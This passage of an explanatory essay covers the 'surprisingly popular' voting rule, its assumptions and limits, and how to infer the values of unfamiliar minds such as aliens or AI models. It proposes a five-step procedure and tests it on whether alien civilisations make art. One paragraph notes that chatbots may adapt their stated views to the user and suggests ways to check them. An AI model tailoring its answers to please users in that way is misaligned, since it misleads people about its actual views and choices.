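Real answers follow a similar pattern. According to RetailWire, about a third of a group of MIT students correctly said that Philadelphia was not the capital of Pennsylvania, more than the 23% the students had predicted. Across 490 questions, Prelec and colleagues' rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer errors on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge.

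The surprisingly popular rule also helped estimate the prices of modern artworks. For a piece worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive pieces are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge again for every voter. The rule corrects this bias by lowering the share of votes needed for the higher price from 50% to about 25%.

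The proof that the rule works assumes a very large crowd whose members know how common each answer would be in each possible world and reason correctly from their own evidence. It also assumes that some people vote for the wrong answer and that, apart from what everybody knows, each person's evidence depends only on which world is real, not on what other people think. The rule can still work despite some failures of these assumptions. For instance, if people who find prediction hard guess 50%, its result moves closer to a majority vote. But if the crowd's evidence is misleading, the rule may choose a wrong answer that fits that evidence.

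### Minds that cannot answer, or may not answer frankly

The blog post *Surprising Popularity* points out that whoever runs such a survey never has to learn the true answer. The rule could therefore apply to almost any topic, including the morality of abortion, which makes it tempting to use for questions about gods and aliens.

However, the rule finds the right answer about Philadelphia only because people would vote differently if Philadelphia were the capital. Nobody has met an alien, so people would give the same answers whether or not aliens are peaceful. If "peaceful" turned out to be surprisingly popular, we would have learned only about the people who answered, not about aliens.

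Averaging people's guesses about aliens fails for a similar reason. The average estimate for detergent reflected the number of buyers because the buyers were in the survey. A survey about what aliens value would include no aliens, so the average would reflect only human knowledge and values. Averaging might cancel out individual quirks, but not an error that all humans make.

Chatbots can answer questions about their views, but they may adapt their answers to the user. A careful user can keep her own opinion to herself, phrase the question in ways that favour different answers, and compare the chatbot's answers with the choices it makes. She should also ask about the specific subject she cares about. The couples learned little about each other's views on statements they had not discussed, and a chatbot's opinion of the death penalty may reveal little about how it would invest her savings.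 Truth serum payments would help only if the prospect of payment influenced the system's answers and the system understood how to earn it.

### A procedure for unknown minds

When asking is impossible, people can still examine the reasons for a prediction. The following five steps are a proposal, not a tested remedy:

1. State the prediction precisely enough that it could turn out to be false.
2. List everything that makes it seem likely.
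3. Cross out whatever rests only on your own reaction.
4. Ask what process shaped the other mind, and what that process would tend to produce.
5. Look for behaviour that would differ depending on the other mind's motive.

Imagining another person's perspective also seemed sensible but did not reliably improve accuracy, so these steps need testing. Researchers could ask some people to follow the steps before predicting an AI model's choices, then compare their accuracy with that of people who did not follow them. They should also measure confidence, because the steps might make people more certain without making them more accurate.

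The prediction that an advanced civilisation would value art is too vague to be wrong, since one person may picture symphonies and another decorated tools. It is also true by definition for anyone who thinks a civilisation without art can't be advanced. A more precise version is that most civilisations able to send signals between stars put effort into making things they enjoy for their look, sound or form, apart from any use.

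Someone might have several reasons to believe that unknown minds make art. One is that life without art seems empty, but that is only a human reaction, so it should be discarded. Another is that human societies everywhere make art. This is real evidence, but it counts as roughly one observation because those societies share ancestors. A third is that advanced technology leaves time to spare, which makes art possible but doesn't explain why anyone would spend that time on art rather than something else. A fourth is that natural selection can favour displays that attract mates.

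The argument from displays gives the fullest account of how an alien mind might have come to value art. Male bowerbirds build and decorate structures that females inspect before choosing a mate, so natural selection has produced something like decoration in animals only distantly related to humans. This is convergent evolution, though again from a single planet. The argument applies only to species that choose mates by what they see, hear or otherwise sense, and it gives little reason to expect art from machines that have outlived the species that built them. A bowerbird may also value decoration only as a way to get a mate, although natural selection can make decorating enjoyable in itself, as it did with eating.

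Behaviour could help to identify a motive. Suppose astronomers received a signal full of intricate patterns. The senders might enjoy patterns, but they might also want to attract attention, impress rivals or protect the message from transmission errors. If the patterns protect against errors, they should help a receiver restore missing parts of the message. If they are meant to attract attention or impress rivals, the senders should make fewer of them when they expect no audience. Patterns that served no practical purpose, made where the senders expected nobody else to look, would be better evidence that they enjoyed making them.

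Without such evidence, the remaining reasons support a narrower prediction, that species whose ancestors chose mates by display may well make something humans would recognise as art. Nobody knows how many civilisations descend from such species.
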